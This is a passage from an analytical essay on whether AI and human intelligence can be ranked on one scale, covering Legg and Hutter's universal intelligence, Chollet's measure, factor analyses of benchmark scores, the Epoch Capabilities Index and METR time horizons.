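Other methods are more general than Laplace's rule. When a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, but a person soon spots the pattern and predicts every toss. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that no real computer could carry out, would learn any pattern that a short program can generate. Yudkowsky sees an "informal ordering" from methods that work in few of the environments our world produces to methods that work in many. There is no obvious reason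 why humans should be at the top.

The fixed rule does slightly better with the one coin that suits it, so the ordering falls short of dominance. The ordering depends on which environments count, and Yudkowsky counts those the real world is likely to contain. That is enough to answer the theorem, but not to rank two systems that each did better in different parts of the real world.

As for the octopus, Yudkowsky points out that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't. A similar gap in power between AI systems and people would be worth worrying about, and if anyone objects to the phrase "intelligence gap", he says "call it what you like". Chollet had a partial answer. He held that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation, and that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". He was probably right about where much of our power comes from, but AI systems can draw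 on the same books, tools and institutions, so his point is no reason to expect them to remain weak.

Chollet also relied on the observation that AI systems were "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", such as playing Go or classifying images. That was fair in 2017 but is now out of date. His position has also changed. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) called for a definition that would let researchers compare AI systems with one another and with humans. He continued to argue that the builders of language models were "confusing skill and intelligence" in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. In a 2025 post that Willison reproduces, he conceded that a system that passes his first benchmark has at least some ability to adapt to unfamiliar problems.

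Chollet still rejects the idea that intelligence is an "unbounded scalar stat, like height". Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet calls intelligence a conversion ratio with an upper bound and compares improving it to making a ball rounder. But a ratio is still one number, and it would rank any two systems. So Chollet now seems to object less to a single scale than to one without an upper limit.

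### Arbitrary weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that general intelligence exists and comes in degrees. They define it as the ability to use information to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. But they reject the linear model of intelligence, the assumption that one scale can rank all minds, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Their argument is the strongest recent form of the charge because it does not depend on AI systems being narrow.

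To measure general intelligence as a single number, a researcher would have to divide all cognitive work into types of task, weight each type, score a system on each and combine the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that these choices are arbitrary, and that equally plausible choices could produce very different scores for the same system. A general capacity underlying all the scores could settle which choices are right, but they doubt that one exists, even in humans. Seeing the layout of a cluttered room is a highly sophisticated ability, and they see no clear reason to count it as part of the same capacity as solving word puzzles. They add that IQ scores are at best a proxy for other abilities in humans, the one species in which the two correlate, so a language model's high IQ score doesn't establish that it has those other abilities.

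Their argument is strongest when profiles cross, so that each side is better at something. Whether the uneven machine beats the human depends on the weights. It does under seven ninths of all possible weightings, but counting every weighting equally is itself an arbitrary choice. When one profile dominates another, the choice of weights makes no difference. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If that comparison is legitimate without an exact scale, one in which humans rank lower could be legitimate too. They think it unlikely that any machine will outperform people at virtually everything, because people and machines work so differently that people will probably keep some advantages. That forecast could turn out to be wrong as machines improve.

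*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, a 2026 article in Science by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, also describes intelligence as "high-dimensional and relational, not a single quantity". They expect the next explosion to involve many interacting minds, human and artificial, instead of one giant machine. This would undermine a scenario that required a lone superintelligence. Yudkowsky had already told Chollet that it matters little whether there are a hundred agents or one if, from outside, they seem to pursue goals coherently. The important question for a risk argument is whether many systems would act together in that way.

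### Which risk arguments need a scale

The charge most weakens claims about how fast intelligence will grow. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless there is an ordering of intelligence to plot on the graph's vertical axis. But an ordering alone is not enough. Suppose one index gives four successive AI systems scores of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both rank the systems in the same order, but growth is exponential on the first index and steady on the second. To choose between them, researchers would need an interval scale, on which equal numerical steps stand for equal differences in intelligence. Kelly made a similar complaint in 2017, when the experts he consulted agreed that they had no metric for intelligence. He found exponential growth only in the resources going into AI.

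Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has a more modest version. Designing machines is one intellectual activity among many, and a machine that was better at it than people could design a still better designer. This version doesn't require ranking whole minds, but it still requires a quantity of design skill, because successive improvements can get smaller. If the first redesign adds 8 points of design skill and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 16. But researchers could measure progress in design more directly than progress in intelligence, for instance by timing how long a system takes to reach a given result.

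Another reply is to measure AI's effects instead of its intelligence. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI that can accelerate research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years. If "a few" means five, that is 20 times the old pace. Years of progress are a rough unit, and people could disagree about how many a new vaccine is worth. But the estimate does not treat intelligence as a quantity, so the objection that intelligence has many dimensions does not apply to it.

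Some risk arguments need no overall scale of intelligence. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines someone who is better than their sister at one thing and worse at two thousand others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that the count depends on how finely someone divides up the skills. It is harder to answer the supplement's other point, that to foresee the practical effects of AI, people need to know only that machines will surpass them at skills "of immense practical importance".

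A machine might score 2, 2 and 9 on three abilities where a human scores 5, 6 and 4. With equal weights, the machine's average is lower, at 4.3 to the human's 5. But if its one strong ability is breaking into computer systems or designing pathogens, it could still be extremely dangerous, and its average score would hide the danger. The danger would depend on how good the machine is at that one thing and how good the defences against it are.

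Rejecting the linear model can make AI more worrying. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose criticism of the model Chilson and Schwitzgebel endorse and extend, warns that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard. They might see a system fail at a task as simple as counting and conclude that dangerous machines are still far away. Against that inference, Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

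## Whether AI systems' abilities fall on one scale

A researcher can try to put AI systems on a single scale by defining intelligence as a number and then working out what each system would score. Another approach is to give many systems many tests and look for one dimension that summarises the scores, as Spearman did with schoolchildren.

### Numbers fixed by definition

The best-known definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds to those actions. In chess, for instance, the environment is the board, the rules and the opponent, and the reward comes from winning. The intelligence of an agent π is

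Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits and weights of 0.25, 0.125 and about 0.001. A specialist that earned the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the others would score about 0.001. A mediocre learner that earned 0.6 in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the third would score 0.225. By the same reasoning, Legg and Hutter argued that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score below a very basic learning program. They weren't sure that people would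 score especially high either, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accepted this and said they were offering a definition, not a practical test. The choice of weights is a more serious problem. They gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Rejecting it seems right if the aim is to measure useful ability, since a simple environment need not be important.

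Complexity also depends on the "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs the programs. The choice of machine can greatly change an agent's score, although Legg and Hutter thought it mattered little because changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to the length of any program. A difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. If environment A has a complexity of 2 bits and environment B 12 bits on one machine, and the reverse is true on another, an agent that succeeds only in A will score 0.25 on the first machine and about 0.0002 on the second.

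Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the score's dependence on the reference machine has almost no limit. For any agent that a computer could run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. In one of their environments, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with full reward forever, or to "hell", with none. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, every agent that makes the right first move scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001. Even AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

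Leike and Hutter call the contrived machines in these proofs unnatural, but they knew of no satisfactory test of which machines are natural. A test could require that a machine be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. So their result is a mathematical version of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about arbitrary weights.

Another of their theorems limits the reply to Kelly that a machine could be better than people at everything. No agent dominates any other across all computable environments, because for every agent some environment rewards its choices and punishes any departure from them. The reply therefore works only for a limited list of abilities that someone cares about. This is a mild restriction, since few people would be reassured that humans outperform a machine in an environment designed to punish it.

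Chollet's 2019 measure is also a number fixed by definition, but it is based on learning. He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much it practiced, and how far the new tasks differ from the practice. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge, and after ten examples of an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, one solves 80% and the other 40%. By this measure, the first is more intelligent, even if the second would reach 95% after ten thousand examples.

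This number holds only for a chosen scope of tasks. If one system learned puzzles faster than another but languages more slowly, their ranking would depend on how much of each the scope contained. Chollet accepted this and proposed that researchers compare general AI with human intelligence, starting from similar basic knowledge. That standard is sensible for building something like a human mind, but it doesn't rank all minds neutrally. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence.

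### One factor across many benchmarks

Researchers who start from test results treat AI models as test-takers and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) as tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls the analogy with psychometrics "mathematical (rather than cognitive)", so researchers can apply factor analysis to benchmark scores without claiming that models think as people do.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac produced the first large result in 2024. According to Krakauer, they found a positive manifold and a strong general factor, but described what it measured as achievement rather than intelligence. It resembled crystallised ability, and they saw little evidence of fluid ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) later analysed scores from 156 models. A standard check, which compares the factors in the scores with those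 from random data, supported keeping only one.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance that the general dimension accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, raw scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 5 | 77% |

These figures come from somewhat different methods, but all are above the 40% to 60% typical for people. On these benchmarks, AI models' abilities look more one-dimensional than people's.

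Krakauer also found that the first component's share of the variance fell over time. On four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% in the next six months and 64% after that. Krakauer's explanation is that developers had all been making models larger and training them on more data, and then began to specialise, for instance in models that reason at length before answering.

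The last figure rests on four models, which is far too few. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models to destroy any real correlation, the first component still exceeded 64% about one time in twenty, and with four models it would do so more often. A better comparison uses five benchmarks and seven models in each of the two earlier periods, in which the share falls from 92% to 77%. That fall has other possible explanations. Correlations tend to shrink when the test-takers are more alike, and when the best models score so close to 100% that a benchmark can no longer separate them.

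Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how similarly a wider range of benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains only about half the variance in scores. The second is borderline by the usual statistical test. Models that score high on it tend to be strong at agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using a computer, and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The pattern fits what people generally took to be Anthropic's priorities at the time, so it probably reflects a real difference,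 though a small one.

### Why the scores rise together

Gould judged a factor by whether independent knowledge of the things measured supports a common cause. In his nonsense matrix, the price of Swiss cheese correlated with the distance between galaxies because both rose over time. The matrix is a better warning about AI benchmarks than about IQ tests, because the models come from different years. Suppose that among models released in the same year, scores on two benchmarks are unrelated and typically vary by 5 points. If the average on both benchmarks rises from 20 to 50 to 80 over three years, the scores will correlate at 0.96 across all the models. Epoch AI similarly warns about its own correlations that models released far apart in time will rank alike on almost any benchmark.

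This explains some of the general factor but probably not all of it. In Krakauer's data, release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each of the five benchmarks. After he subtracted a straight-line trend from each, every correlation was still positive, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, similarly corrected for model size across 19 language and reasoning tasks, and the average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Neither correction is complete, because progress may not follow a straight line and size is only one of the things that improve a model.

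The comparison with the nonsense matrix is also limited because cheese prices and galaxies are unrelated, while benchmark scores rise partly for the same reasons, such as more computing power and training data. It is harder to tell whether those inputs build one general capacity or many separate skills, possibilities that Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, developers have to work on each skill separately, but they work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in either case.

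Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic had worked hard on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is also evidence for it. Epoch AI treats neither as decisive, because developers might buy such data even if training on it also improved other skills. It suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark that none has trained for, to see whether the scores follow the general dimension. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models have trained on.

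Some of the correlation could also come from shared training data, since most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and may pick up the same skills together without any general capacity. Benchmark designers and developers also respond to each other, with designers writing tests that separate current models and developers then working to raise their scores on those tests. Lewontin complained that makers of IQ tests choose questions whose results agree. His complaint applies with more force to AI benchmarks, because developers can see many of the tests their models will take.

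In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) reject "realism", their term for the assumption that a trait called intelligence explains success on benchmarks. Instead of searching for such a trait, they propose measuring "generality", a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. This keeps the claim that one number can summarize performance and drops the claim that a single trait causes it, which is a reasonable way to avoid reification. But someone still has to choose the distribution. They also point out that one system can fail on trivial tasks and another on the hardest, yet both have the same average, so they want evaluators to look at how success varies with difficulty as well.

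### The Epoch Capabilities Index and its units

The most developed attempt at a single number for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks. It assigns each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it should score 27%. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take. Epoch AI then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the zero and the size of a point are arbitrary.

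Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, and acknowledges that a highly specialised model can get a low score while being very capable in its own field. It also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a model might rate 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. More controversially, Epoch AI treats the general scale as an interval scale. It describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

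Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI has a good y-axis. The S-shaped curve in the index determines its intervals, making the step from 50% to 88% twice as large as the step from 27% to 50%. On a straight line, it would be only 1.7 times as large. Other curves can fit benchmark data about as well. Lewis concedes that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture, partly because models' index scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with their simple ranks.

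He is more concerned that benchmarks change along with the models. Progress in AI might be slowing while newer benchmarks are more sensitive to small improvements, which together could look like steady growth. The equation can separate these effects only if every benchmark follows the same kind of curve, merely shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data establish little more than an order. The index showed progress speeding up in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. But benchmark developers were then producing many new tests of reasoning, which Lewis found to be about 1.5 times as sensitive, on average, as older ones. He suggests that the change in tests may account for some of the apparent acceleration.

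Kearns gives another example of how much the units matter. With raw percentages, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance shared by the 19 tasks. Kearns then used a logit transformation, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so that a rise from 89% to 99% counts about six times as much as a rise from 50% to 60%. This produced two factors of similar size, accounting for about 41% and 37%. Because Kearns allowed the factors to correlate, a general factor could still emerge from the correlation between them, as one did from Thurstone's factors. But the number of main dimensions an analyst finds in AI ability may depend on how they scale the scores.

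The units matter even more when measuring growth. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Lewis gives 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability rose in proportion to minutes, that one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the invention of computers to Opus 4.5. Epoch AI's rough conversion equates five index points with one doubling of the time horizon, which would make the update worth six or seven points, about a third of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

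Lewis's argument is convincing against anyone who reads the shape of a growth curve straight from either graph. It is much weaker against the claim that newer models are better than older ones, which only requires ranking the models. It also doesn't prevent anyone from recording when a model first completes a given task. Lewis leaves open the possibility that a future theory will give intelligence a scale with a physical meaning, as thermodynamics did for temperature.

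### People and models on the same axes

All these factor analyses compare models with other models. One dimension might summarise those differences well and still be useless for comparing models with people. Most people score close to 100% on some benchmarks of abstract puzzles but do little better than guessing on graduate science questions. Many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single number can rank those models and people correctly on both kinds of test.

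An extended version of the Epoch index, fitted in August 2026, uses four axes and includes groups of people as test-takers. The axes roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-and-answer tests. The best models scored above every human group in scientific knowledge and level with skilled generalists at agentic work, but human experts were still ahead on the puzzles. The comparison on older tests means little, because nobody had run the latest models on them.

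Four axes predicted held-out scores much better than one axis did. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, so the analysts had to add assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people on every axis. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently on agentic work. The axis labels are also interpretations. The puzzle axis is called "fluid intelligence" on the basis of a few benchmarks, and treating that as a real faculty would repeat the mistake Gould saw in Thurstone's primary abilities.

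Direct comparisons between people and models also show different patterns of strength. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. One was Raven's matrices, a standard measure of fluid intelligence in which the test-taker completes a pattern. Models generally did better when the patterns were in text. People did better with pictures, averaging 81% in earlier research, against about 44% for text in a small pilot. In another test, which involved searching boxes for hidden tokens, people mainly had trouble remembering where they had looked. Some models did badly when the boxes appeared only as images, even if they had a full record of their moves. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with images alone and 0.99 when text described the same boxes. Across the models, scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices had almost no correlation (0.09) with average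 performance on ordinary benchmarks, although ten models are too few to estimate this precisely.

When the tasks were in text, the best models matched or exceeded the human range on all three tests. With images, even strong models were unreliable. Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score on an easy image test in all three runs, but averaged 0.79 on the hard version, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy version, with a standard deviation of 0.38 across three identical runs. Haznitrama and colleagues take this as a sign of "a consistency limit rather than a capability gap". An average can't distinguish the two, because a model that gets a perfect score in half its runs and zero in the rest has the same average as one that scores 0.5 every time. All ten models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.
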